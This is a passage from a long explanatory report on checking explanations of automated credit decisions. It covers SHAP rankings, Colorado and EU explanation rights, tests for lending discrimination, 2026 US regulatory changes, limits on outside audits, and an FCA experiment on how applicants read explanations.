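The CFPB cited the 2022 circular to support its view that lenders must be able to validate explanation methods applied after a model is built. The reasons must still be accurate, even though a lender could now object that the circular no longer applies. A lender that has never tested its method has little basis for claiming that its reasons are accurate. The repetition and deletion tests described earlier would be a reasonable start, provided the lender applies them to the final list of grouped reasons as well as to the raw contributions.

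### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado's governor signed a law on automated decisions on May 14, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It replaced a broader 2024 law and, according to the National Law Review, concentrates on transparency, notice and recourse for consumers. It covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people, including lending decisions. Adverse outcomes under the act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, include decisions that deny a consumer access to a service.

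A company has 30 days after an adverse outcome to give the consumer a plain-language description of the technology's role, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The consumer can also request the personal data the system used, correct factual errors and ask for meaningful human review. The National Law Review reports that Colorado adopted rules for the act on November 19, 2026. The rules require companies to provide human review to the extent commercially reasonable, and a company that refuses it as too costly or impractical needs specific evidence. Lenders may use their federal notices to meet the disclosure duty if those notices also satisfy the state's requirements.

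A ranking alone would not be enough to describe the system's role, because it lists only what moved the score. The description has to cover how the lender used the score, for instance whether crossing the threshold led to an automatic decline or only to an officer's review. The right to see the data also helps when a letter is short, because it lets an applicant find an error in a feature that the letter doesn't name, such as a wrongly recorded credit limit.

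Consumers may have to wait for enforcement. xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law in April 2026, and the Justice Department asked to join the case on its side. On April 27 a magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the law until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has 28 days to file that request after final rules are adopted for the 2024 law or any law that replaces it, according to National Law Review's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026). Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) reports that both sides had asked for the delay.

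The order ties its timetable to the rules for the new act, and the National Law Review describes it as temporarily restricting enforcement of that act too. The restriction will probably still apply on January 1, since xAI needs time to file and the court needs time to rule. The act would then be in effect, but the attorney general could not yet enforce it.

### Explanations under European law

European rules give applicants a right to an explanation but do not set out a list of principal reasons. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) describes three sources of this right that matter for credit.

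The first is the General Data Protection Regulation, which the EU's Court of Justice interpreted in February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian consumer a contract because of a poor score from the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She later obtained a score showing very good credit standing, but couldn't find out how the agency had calculated the earlier one. The agency argued that the details were trade secrets.

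The court held that she was entitled to all relevant information about the "procedure and principles" by which the automated system had used her data to reach its result. This information must be concise, intelligible and easy to access, and trade secrecy is not an absolute defense against providing it. Bauer and colleagues believe the duty could in principle extend even to a model's learned parameters if these helped her understand or contest the result, though few consumers could make sense of parameters on their own.

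They read the judgment as favoring counterfactuals. On that reading, a ranking alone would not be enough, because it doesn't show which changes would have led to a different result. A lender could add one or more counterfactuals to the ranking, with a short description of the data and the threshold.

The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive goes into more detail. When a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness, Article 18(8) requires member states to give the consumer a right to request human intervention, including a clear explanation of the assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision. As Bauer and colleagues quote it, the directive also describes a right to express one's own view and request a review of the decision, and it calls for an explanation to include "the main variables". A ranking can supply those variables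 but can't explain the logic or the risks, and it can't replace a person who can reconsider the case.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk AI system has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, so a lender using one must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Bauer and colleagues note that the act doesn't make clear how this explanation differs from the information that data protection law already requires. They suggest that Article 86 may be a safeguard for cases that other rules miss.

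A ranking could help describe the main elements of a decision that rested on the score, but, as under Colorado's law, it leaves out the system's role. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in the National Law Review in July 2026, reported that an amending law had postponed the act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The earlier date covers uses such as credit scoring. The right in Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so a declined applicant probably can't rely on it before then.

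## Looking for discrimination in individual rankings

A ranking can expose discrimination when a protected characteristic makes a large contribution, as race would have under the old Household Finance scoring guide. It can also expose an obvious proxy for such a characteristic, such as postcode, which carries information about race. With independent replacement, any nonzero contribution proves that the model uses the feature.

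A contribution of zero proves much less, because the applicant and the reference may live in the same postcode. An auditor who suspects postcode matters should choose references from other postcodes.

The auditor also has to recognize the proxy. Few people would question "length of credit history", though it carries information about age and how recently someone came to the country. To find proxies that aren't obvious, an analyst can train a separate model to predict each applicant's group from the lender's features and see which ones it relies on. Those features aren't necessarily improper, since they can also predict default.

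### Gaps that no single ranking shows

Suppose a lender declines everyone with utilization above 60 percent, and 1,000 people apply from each of two groups. The lender declines 200 people (20 percent) from group A and 400 (40 percent) from group B. The rankings correctly list utilization as the top reason for all 600, so an auditor could recompute every ranking without finding an error. She might notice that two-thirds of the declined applicants belong to group B, but the same would happen if the groups had equal decline rates and twice as many people from group B had applied. To see the difference in decline rates, she has to count the approved applicants too.

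Rankings also fail when a model draws group information from many weak proxies. Suppose the lender adds 30 yes/no features to the loan model, such as the type of phone an applicant uses. Each is present for 60 percent of group B and 40 percent of group A, and each adds 0.25 to the score. A typical applicant from group B has 18 of them and a typical applicant from group A has 12, so the features raise the group B applicant's score by 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 more.

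Suppose both applicants now have a past delinquency and no other problem. If the average member of group A without any of the four original problems still scores −4.0, the applicant from group A scores −2.8 and passes. The applicant from group B scores −1.3, and the lender declines her. Compared with the group A average, her delinquency contributes 1.2, while each of the 18 features she has contributes only 0.15. The delinquency therefore ranks first, although the 30 features together contribute more. Any one of these features would identify an applicant's group correctly 60 percent of the time. All 30 together would do so about 86 percent of the time, if they are unrelated within each group and the groups are equal in size.

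Conditional replacement can cause the opposite error by crediting a characteristic that the model never reads. Suppose an auditor adds a column for group to the records of the lender with the 60 percent cutoff, and explains the decision itself, with a decline counted as 1. For a declined applicant from group B, learning her group raises the expected decline rate from the overall 30 percent to 40 percent, and then learning her utilization raises it to 100. In the other order, utilization accounts for the whole rise and group adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, the contributions are 0.05 for group and 0.65 for utilization.

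The lender doesn't have the race column, so an auditor would be wrong to take the 0.05 as proof that the lender used race. With independent replacement, group gets zero and utilization gets 0.70. The 0.05 does reflect a real difference between the groups, but the decline rates show that difference more directly.

### Tests that compare groups of applicants

#### Decline rates

The auditor starts with every application from some period, approved or declined, sorts them by group and computes each group's decline rate. In the utilization example, the gap is 20 percentage points. With 1,000 applicants in each group, its standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000) = 0.02, so the gap is ten standard errors from zero, too large to plausibly be due to chance. The same gap would be 2.2 standard errors from zero with 50 applicants per group and 1.7 with 30, which is below the usual threshold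 of 1.96.

Auditors often then compare applicants with similar finances. This is sensible, but it can hide the rule they are supposed to examine. The lender declines everyone above 60 percent utilization and no one below it, whichever group they belong to, so the gap between the groups disappears when an auditor controls for utilization. An auditor who does this has assumed that the cutoff is justified.

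Many American lenders don't know their applicants' race, because Regulation B restricts asking about it for most loans other than mortgages. Analysts then estimate it from surnames and addresses, and wrong guesses shrink the measured gap. If the estimate is right for 80 percent of each group and the errors are unrelated to utilization, the people labeled as group B have a decline rate of 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 20 = 36 percent. Those labeled as group A have a rate of 24 percent, so the auditor measures a gap of 12 points instead of 20.

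#### Matched applications

To find out whether the model treats people with the same finances differently depending on their group, the auditor copies a real application and leaves the finances unchanged. She replaces the protected characteristic, if the model uses it, and its proxies with values from a comparable applicant in the other group. She then scores the copy, repeats this for many applications, and counts how many decisions change.

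The auditor has to change the proxies together. Changing one of the 30 weak proxies moves the declined applicant's score only from −1.3 to −1.55, and she is still declined. Giving the applicant the typical group A profile, with 12 of the proxies instead of 18, moves her score to −2.8, and she passes.

This test finds nothing for the lender with the utilization cutoff. The auditor could count utilization as a proxy and change it too, but then the applicants' finances would no longer match, and a person with lower utilization may be a better risk. The lender applies one cutoff to everybody, and comparing matched applications can't show whether that cutoff is justified.

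#### Average contributions by group

Scott Lundberg, who co-created SHAP, proposed a way to compare contributions between groups in *Explaining Quantitative Measures of Fairness* (2020). The analyst computes every applicant's contributions against the same reference, averages each feature's contributions within each group, and subtracts one group's averages from the other's. Each applicant's contributions add up to her score minus the reference score, so the differences across all features add up to the gap between the groups' average scores.

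Suppose in the original loan model, 5 percent of group A and 25 percent of group B have both a short history and high utilization. A past delinquency appears in 20 percent of group A's files and 15 percent of group B's. Recent inquiries appear in 20 percent of group A's files and 30 percent of group B's. The reference is the applicant with none of the four problems.

| Feature | Average contribution, group A | Average contribution, group B | Difference |
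|---|---|---|---|
| Short history | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| High utilization | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Past delinquency | 0.24 | 0.18 | −0.06 |
| Recent inquiries | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.36 |

Group B's average score is 0.36 higher, and history and utilization account for most of the gap. Delinquency has the largest average contribution in group A but slightly narrows the gap. Lundberg demonstrated the method on simulated credit data, where he could introduce an error, such as under-reported income for women, and check that it appeared in the difference for income.

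This method also finds the weak proxies. Each of the 30 has an average difference of only 0.05, but together the differences add up to 1.5. The analyst doesn't need to know in advance which features are proxies, because she can sort all the features by their average differences.

A gap in average scores may hardly affect who gets a loan, however, if most of it comes from applicants far below the threshold. To examine the gap in decisions, the analyst can explain the decision itself, coded as 1 for a decline and 0 for an approval. With the 60 percent cutoff and a reference below it, utilization contributes an average of 0.20 in group A and 0.40 in group B, so it accounts for the entire 20-point gap in decline rates. This identifies the feature responsible but doesn't show whether the lender has a good reason to use it.

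#### A less discriminatory model

The last test is whether the lender could predict default as well with a smaller gap. An analyst builds alternatives, for instance by removing or replacing a feature, moving a cutoff, or retraining the model with a penalty on the gap. She then compares their decline rates and default rates on applications she didn't use to build them. In this invented comparison, the third rule uses only carried debt, the part of a card balance that predicted default in the earlier example.

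| Rule | Declined, group A | Declined, group B | Gap | Default rate among approved applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization above 60% | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 5.0% |
| Utilization above 75% | 12% | 26% | 14 points | 6.0% |
| High carried debt | 24% | 33% | 9 points | 5.0% |

Raising the cutoff narrows the gap, but the lender takes on riskier loans. The rule based on carried debt cuts the gap by more than half at the same default rate and approves slightly more people overall. But it declines 4 percent of group A who would otherwise have had a chance of a loan.

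The default rates are less certain than they look, because the analyst has to estimate whether people approved only under a new rule would have repaid. If she tries hundreds of models, the best one may also have scored highest partly by chance, so she should check it on fresh data.

### Whether explanations are equally accurate for each group

An auditor who relies on contributions should also check that they describe the model equally well for every group, because a single overall figure can hide a poor match for a small group. If a local surrogate matches the model's decisions 92 percent of the time for group A and 72 percent for group B, and group B makes up a tenth of the applicants, the overall figure is still 90 percent.

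Two studies from 2022 found such differences. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, by Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, tested four explanation methods on data from finance, health care, college admissions and criminal justice. The surrogates' fidelity, or how closely they imitated the model, differed significantly between protected groups. Training the surrogates with methods designed to protect the worst-served group narrowed the difference in some settings. *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, by Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, compared six methods on three datasets and also measured stability. It found gaps more often with complex, nonlinear models, and more often with SHAP and integrated gradients than with some other methods.

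In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024), Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues later used simulations and census data to show that the gaps between groups come partly from the data and the model, so a new explanation method may not remove them. The gaps grew when the groups had different feature values, when the features related to the outcome differently in each group, and when the data omitted a relevant feature. None of these studies shows how large the gaps are in a lender's current system, but an auditor can measure them by running the deletion tests separately for each group.

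### What federal law counts as discrimination

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which is when a neutral practice disproportionately harms one group without sufficient justification. Auditors can test for disparate treatment with matched applications, and for disparate impact by comparing decline rates and searching for a better model. The lender's utilization cutoff could be unlawful only under a disparate-impact standard, unless the lender adopted it to exclude group B.

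According to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical account by the National Consumer Law Center, Regulation B contained such a standard, called the effects test, from 1977 until 2026. The old official comment allowed a practice with a disproportionate effect if it served a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well by less disparate means. Under that test, the carried-debt rule would have been strong evidence against the utilization cutoff.

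CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on April 22, removed the effects test, effective July 21. The new comment still prohibits neutral criteria that act as proxies, but only if the lender "designed or applied" them intending to favor or disfavor people because of a protected characteristic.

An auditor applying this standard needs evidence of intent. A ranking can show that postcode contributed 1.4, but she would need design documents, emails or records of rejected models to learn why the lender included it. With a trained model, there may be no intent to find, because training could give weight to 30 weak proxies without anyone at the lender knowing that they reveal an applicant's group.

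#### The arguments over the rule

The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws that mention the consequences of an action, such as the housing law, which includes the phrase "otherwise make unavailable", but the credit law has no similar phrase. The earlier rule relied instead on congressional reports, including a 1976 Senate report that invited courts to consider the effects of a lender's practices.

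Opponents reply that in 2015 the Supreme Court also allowed such claims under the housing law's section on real-estate loans, which doesn't mention effects either. The CFPB answers that this section contains an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless if only intentional discrimination counted, and that the credit law contains nothing similar. Opponents also argue that the credit law bases punitive damages partly on how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB responds that this provision may only distinguish degrees of intent.

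The two sides also disagree about the consequences. The CFPB fears that lenders worried about disparate impact will adjust their policies to balance results by race, which it thinks may violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It also says disparate-impact liability could burden developers of AI models that might expand access to credit. In *Final Regulation B rule will provide clarity and protect consumers*, America's Credit Unions likewise expects the change to reduce uncertainty and avoid discouraging inclusive credit programs. Opponents told the CFPB that intentional discrimination is hard to prove, especially when an automated model makes the decision.

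The search for a less discriminatory model shows why this dispute is hard to settle. An analyst who chooses the carried-debt rule partly because it narrows the gap is taking group results into account, which worries the CFPB. But the rule never uses an applicant's group, and it predicts default as well as the old one. The opponents' point about proof is harder to answer, because a standard based on intent would probably miss a model that picked up weak proxies in training.

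Supporters of the rule asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still estimate applicants' race to test their own compliance. The CFPB declined to add this to the regulation, saying such guidance would be too detailed. It also left the courts to decide whether statistical gaps alone can establish disparate treatment.

### Housing law, state law and the lawsuits

The CFPB's rule doesn't change the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, refinancing and home equity loans. Mondaq, in a commentary that favors the rule, expects the largest effects in credit cards, personal loans, car loans and some business lending.

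National Law Review's *HUD Proposes Changes to Its Implementation of the Fair Housing Act’s Disparate* (2026) describes a three-step test that a 2013 regulation set out for housing. The claimant must first prove that a practice has a discriminatory effect. The lender must then prove that the practice is necessary for a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. If the lender succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve that interest.

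An auditor's tests match these steps fairly well. Decline rates show the effect, repayment records help assess whether the policy is necessary, and the search for alternatives covers the last step. The Supreme Court also requires a robust causal connection between the policy and the gap. Comparing the features' average contributions by group can help establish that connection by identifying the features responsible.

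In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed removing its disparate-impact regulations and leaving questions of disparate impact to the courts. HUD objected that the regulations presumed discrimination whenever outcomes differed between groups, as ABA Banking Journal's *HUD proposes to remove disparate impact from Fair Housing Act rule* (2026) reports. The American Bankers Association had said that the current version of the regulations puts necessary lending practices at risk. Even if HUD repeals them, the 2015 Supreme Court decision would still allow disparate-impact claims.

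Some states are moving in the other direction. On July 31, 2026, Illinois enacted a law that applies a disparate-impact standard to loans and credit cards from January 1, 2027. Orrick's *Illinois expands state disparate-impact liability to lending and credit decisions* (2026) explains that lending criteria with a discriminatory effect are unlawful if they aren't necessary for a substantial, legitimate interest or if another practice could serve that interest. When the Illinois Department of Human Rights announced the bill, it said that federal protections were eroding. The law doesn't define "financial institution", and Consumer Finance Monitor's *Illinois Enacts Disparate Impact Standard for Credit Decisions* (2026) says this leaves room for dispute over whether the law covers online lenders and other nonbanks.

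New Jersey's regulations also apply disparate impact to lending. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders in April 2026 that credit decisions with a disparate impact may violate state law, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends* (2026). Attorneys general from 14 states have issued joint guidance that recommends scrutinizing machine-learning tools for discriminatory outcomes. The Federal Trade Commission, however, announced on August 7 that it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims. A lender that uses one credit card model nationwide may therefore have to test it for effects in Illinois even if no federal agency asks for the results.

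Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs filed the first in Washington, D.C., on May 27. One of the plaintiffs is SolasAI, whose software was one of the tools FinRegLab evaluated. National Law Review's *Fair Housing Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Rollback* (2026) summarizes their complaint, which alleges that the CFPB exceeded its authority, failed to assess the rule's effects properly and gave the public too little time to comment. The CFPB regards the roughly 64,500 comments it received as proof that people had enough time.

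The plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the revised rule while the case proceeds, and the two sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed the second suit on October 29. The revised rule stays in force unless a court sets it aside. The CFPB acknowledges that courts ultimately decide what the credit law means, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that law covers disparate impact.

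## Checking explanations supplied by the lender

Many people who want to check a lender's decisions can't run its model. A consumer group, for instance, might collect the records of several thousand applicants, along with the lender's decisions and explanations. Without the model, the group can only compare the explanations with one another and with the decisions.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes adversarial situations, such as a lender explaining its own decision, from cooperative ones. A developer looking for a fault in her own model wants the most revealing explanation she can get. A declined applicant may want to contest the decision, but the lender writes the explanation and would prefer that she had no grounds to contest it. She may also never deal with the lender again, so it has little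 to lose by misleading her.

The lender can choose among many defensible explanations without falsifying anything. In the loan example, it can put delinquency or utilization first by changing the reference. Bordt and colleagues found similar freedom elsewhere. In a toy example with two groups, explaining one case against everyone instead of against its own group moved almost all of the contribution from one feature to another. On German Credit, each applicant had more than 100 different counterfactuals. The choice of model adds to this freedom. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one applicant under boosted trees also worked under logistic regression. A dishonest lender can go further and make its explanations look harmless.

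Bordt and colleagues conclude that nobody can determine which explanation is correct, because a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. A regulator could still narrow the lender's choice of explanations by fixing the method, its settings and the reference in advance, leaving the lender free to choose only the model.

### Testing a rule on other applicants

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many cases an outside auditor needs. The auditor receives a random sample of cases, each with its decision and explanation, and can't submit records of her own. An explanation is a region around the case and a simple rule that should give the model's decision for everyone in that region. For example, if the lender tells an applicant that it declines people with a short history and high utilization, the region is everyone with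 both, and the rule is "decline".

The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision. In the loan model, applicants with only these two problems score −2.4, so the lender approves them. If they make up a fifth of the region, the local loss is 0.2. If the lender adds recent inquiries to the description, the loss falls to zero, because everyone with all three problems is above the threshold.

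The auditor chooses a limit γ, such as 0.1, and estimates the share of all applicants whose explanations have a local loss of at least γ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this share to the average loss, because the average can be the same for a few terrible explanations as for many mediocre ones. They also stress that a low loss is necessary but not sufficient for trust. A region that contained only the applicant herself would have a loss of zero, but she would learn nothing new from the explanation.

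### Why small regions need so many cases

To test a rule, the auditor needs other applicants from the same region. By the sampling formula used earlier, 59 applicants with no errors are enough to put the local loss at about 5 percent or less. Suppose the region covers half the range of each feature it restricts, half of all applicants fall within the covered half of each range, and the features are independent.

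| Features the region restricts | Share of applicants in the region | Expected number among 20,000 applications | Applications needed to expect 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 2,500 | 472 |
| 10 | about 1 in 1,000 | 20 | about 60,000 |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 0.02 | about 62 million |

A short rule is easy to test even if the model has hundreds of features. Anchors, a later method by Ribeiro and colleagues, produces such rules and searches for ones that cover large regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that an auditor can check such rules on tabular data with few features. Correlation between features also makes checking easier, because a region around a typical applicant then contains more people than the table shows.

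An auditor with only a few applicants per region might hope to pool the weak evidence from thousands of regions. The lower bound rules this out in the worst case. Let λ be the share of the population in the smallest region. For any auditing procedure, there is a model and a set of explanations for which the procedure gives an inaccurate estimate at least a third of the time, if it has no more than

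n = c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε))

cases. Here c₀ and c₁ are constants, and ε is the larger of two tolerances: ε₁, the proportion by which the auditor may blur the limit γ, and ε₂, the error she allows in the estimated share. When ε is small, halving the smallest region nearly doubles the number of cases.

The theorem assumes that γ is below 1/3, that both tolerances are below 1/48 and that λ is below ε₂². The smallest region must therefore hold fewer than 1 in 2,304 applicants, so the theorem covers the example with 20 features but not the one with ten. Every case must also have at least one feature whose exact value almost nobody shares, such as a precise account balance. The invented loan model doesn't meet this condition because its four features are all yes/no.

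Because the result concerns the worst case, it doesn't prove that an audit of a particular lender would fail. The proof also includes a factor of 1/2,592, so the formula is better evidence of how fast the required number of cases grows than of the number itself.

The upper bound comes from a simple procedure. The auditor splits her cases into two parts and uses the second to test the explanations in the first. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, she needs at most

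1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases, whatever the model, provided every region holds at least a share λ of applicants. With γ = 0.2 and ε₁ = 0.5, the second term is 100/λ. That is 2,000 cases if every region holds 5 percent of applicants, but about 100 million if the smallest holds one in a million.

*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) supports the negative result for explanations whose rule gives the whole region one decision. The paper studies how to estimate the average decision in each case's region, which an auditor needs to test such a rule. Its bounds depend on how many cases can lie outside one another's regions, so large, overlapping regions are easy to audit and many small, separate ones are hard. Estimating the average can be hard even if the auditor knows the model, because she also has to learn how common each kind of applicant is within a region.

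### What these results mean for SHAP

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg note that Shapley methods fall outside their definition, because a list of contributions doesn't include a region or a local rule. Their theorem therefore doesn't show whether SHAP rankings are hard to audit. If the lender discloses the applicant's score and the reference score, an outsider can check that the contributions add up to the first minus the second. An outsider can also check that applicants with identical records get identical lists, but a wrong list could pass both checks.

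In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what even an honest explanation reveals about the model. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models the lender might be using, measured by how well models in that set can fit random labels. For decision trees of unlimited depth, SHAP explanations are not informative. The SHAP contributions depend only on the model's average score and its scores for records that share at least one exact value with the applicant's. If the features are continuous, a deep tree can treat those records differently from everyone else's, so the contributions reveal almost nothing about how the lender treats other people.

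SHAP is informative for a tree of limited depth. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest that lenders disclose how simple or smooth their models are, or certify that an explanation changes little for similar applicants. But the SHAP result covers only a single shallow tree, and lenders' models often add up hundreds of trees. Even an informative explanation may narrow the possibilities only slightly. These limits don't make the contributions wrong for the applicant who receives them.

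### Counterfactuals from a truthful lender

An auditor who can submit her own records may need far fewer cases. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) study how she can test whether a model is sensitive to one feature, such as postcode, meaning that two records that differ only in postcode can get different decisions. Without explanations, she can submit random pairs of such records. If the decision differs in 1 percent of pairs, she needs 299 pairs for a 95 percent chance of seeing a difference.

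An auditor can work out the relative weights of a linear model's features from one counterfactual. The lender returns the nearest record that would get the opposite decision, and the change in each feature is proportional to that feature's weight. Suppose all features are on a common scale, and the nearest approved record has utilization lower by 0.6, inquiries lower by 0.2 and the same postcode. Utilization then has three times the weight of inquiries, and postcode has none. This works only if the lender lets every feature change. Counterfactuals meant as advice often hold some features fixed, and an unchanged postcode would then not show that postcode has no weight.

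For a decision tree, the lender can return the path of splits that led to the decision. The auditor changes values along the path to reach other branches until the feature she is looking for appears. Yadav and colleagues tried this on a dataset of credit card defaults, with the applicant's sex as the feature to find.

| Maximum depth of the tree | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random testing |
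|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| 12 | 629 | 36 | 276 |
| 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

The comparison may make the paths look more useful than they are. The search stops as soon as sex appears on a path, but a tree can split on sex and still reach the same decision on both sides. Random testing stops only when a decision changes.

These savings also depend on the lender telling the truth. If it answers from a different model than the one it uses, the auditor can't detect this from the answers, and Yadav and colleagues suggest giving the model to a trusted third party. If she trusts the decisions but not the explanations, checking the explanations can take more queries than auditing without them. Checking a region rule's stated accuracy to within one percentage point takes on the order of 10,000 records, while she can detect a feature that matters in 1 percent of pairs with on the order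 of 100 random pairs. She can easily confirm that a counterfactual gets the opposite decision, but proving that no closer record does is computationally hard for some models.

### Proving how the lender computed an explanation

Cryptography can replace some of this trust. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the lender first publishes a commitment, a string that ties it to one model without revealing the model's weights. The lender then sends each applicant a decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets the applicant verify, without seeing the weights, that the lender computed the explanation correctly from the committed model. The lender and the applicant each supply part of the random number that determines LIME's altered copies, so neither can choose the copies.

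The researchers tested the system on census data and two credit datasets, using 300 altered copies per explanation. For a neural network with two layers of 16 units, generating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it about 0.12 seconds. At that speed, one server could produce proofs for 2,000 declined applicants in 50 hours. But proofs for a large lending model could take much longer, because this network was small and the random forests they also tested had only five or six trees.

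A valid proof doesn't show that the explanation is good. In the earlier LIME example, the lender could commit to whichever width produced the ranking it preferred and still supply a valid proof. The proof also doesn't show that the model is fair or that the lender built it honestly. For the question of honesty, Yadav and colleagues point to separate proofs of how a model was trained.

*ZK-Value* (2026) offers similar proofs for Shapley values, but these values measure how much each training record is worth to a model, so the proofs can't verify how much each feature contributed to one applicant's prediction.

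### Access to the model

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors should have more access to the model. Each further level of access lets an auditor answer questions that the previous level leaves open.

| What the auditor has | What she can find out | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Cases, decisions and explanations | whether rules with large regions hold | whether rules with small regions hold |
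| The ability to submit records | how changes in a feature affect decisions | whether real applicants get the same model |
| The model file | exact contributions against any reference | how the lender trained the model |
| The code and training data as well | whether retraining changes the reasons | why the lender preferred this model |

Being able to submit records to the model largely solves the problem of small regions. Even if a region holds few real applicants, the auditor can create 59 realistic records inside it and test the rule on them. To check that she is testing the right model, she can resubmit 60 random past applications and compare the results with the lender's original scores. If all 60 match, the same limit of about 5 percent applies to the share of past applications that this model would score differently.

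Some questions are difficult to answer even with access to the whole model. Li (2026), in *The Complexity of Auditing Disclosure-Robust Defeasible Explanations*, looks for the smallest set of facts that settles a decision whatever the applicant discloses later. The problem is computationally hard in the worst case, but for small decision trees on credit, income and medical data, simplified to yes/no features, two to four facts were enough and an exact audit was practical.

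Bordt and colleagues advise an auditor who can submit records to ignore the lender's explanations and test the decisions directly. That is good advice for finding discrimination, because a lender has no reason to choose explanations that reveal it. But American lenders must also give applicants accurate reasons, so someone has to check those reasons too. An auditor can recompute them with the lender's stated method and reference, and then with a reference of her own. Even with the code and training data, she would struggle to show that the lender should have chosen a different model that predicts equally well. Bordt and colleagues also warn that such an examination can take more staff and money than an auditor has.

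## What reviewers and applicants take from the rankings

People can misread an accurate ranking, or understand it and still decide badly. Experiments on readers therefore measure whether an explanation helps people understand the model better, whether it makes them trust the model more, and whether it improves their decisions. In February 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British lenders, published an experiment on credit decisions that measured understanding, decisions, and people's confidence in their ability to challenge a decision, but not their trust in the model.

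### The FCA's experiment

In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,860 UK adults online and asked them to imagine being the applicant in five credit card applications. Participants saw each applicant's profile, the lender's decision and an explanation, then accepted or challenged the decision, and they earned money for correct answers. The researchers had built a small decision tree from real credit files and counted a decision as correct if it matched their own prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment.

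Each participant received one of four kinds of explanation at random. The "all data" version listed everything available to the algorithm, along with each item's source and its average among past applicants, but didn't identify which items mattered. The "features" version listed only the items the algorithm used, how important each was and whether it helped or hurt, so it was the closest to a per-case ranking. The "combined" version added averages and sources to that list, and the "combined with rule" version also gave the exact rule behind the decision. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

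| Decision | Judged correctly with all data | Change with features | Change with combined | Change with combined and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct rejection | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejection based on false data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Rejection that relied on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Rejection that ignored relevant features | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
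| All five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |

The feature list helped slightly when the data were false. The algorithm had counted a debt collection account that didn't appear in the applicant's profile, and the mismatch may have been easier to spot in a shorter list.

The list did harm when the algorithm's logic was at fault. In one case, the applicant earned £180,000 and was using 11 percent of her credit limit, but the algorithm rejected her for a single debt collection account. The letter reproduced in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) listed only that account. Her profile still showed her income, but only the all-data letter compared it with the £43,166 average for past applicants. Adding the rule to the combined version lowered the share of participants who challenged this decision from 71 to 59 percent. Belton and colleagues suspect that participants checked whether the lender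 had followed its rule and stopped asking whether the rule was sensible, though the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

The overall averages depend on the mix of cases. Three of the five decisions were wrong rejections, so someone who challenged every rejection would have scored 80 percent. The explanations made no significant difference to judgments of correct decisions, so the gap would be smaller at a lender that made fewer mistakes. The two errors of logic are also debatable, because a lender might reasonably refuse either applicant. Both were high earners, but one had a debt in collection, and the other had a late or overdue account and was using 80 percent of her credit limit.

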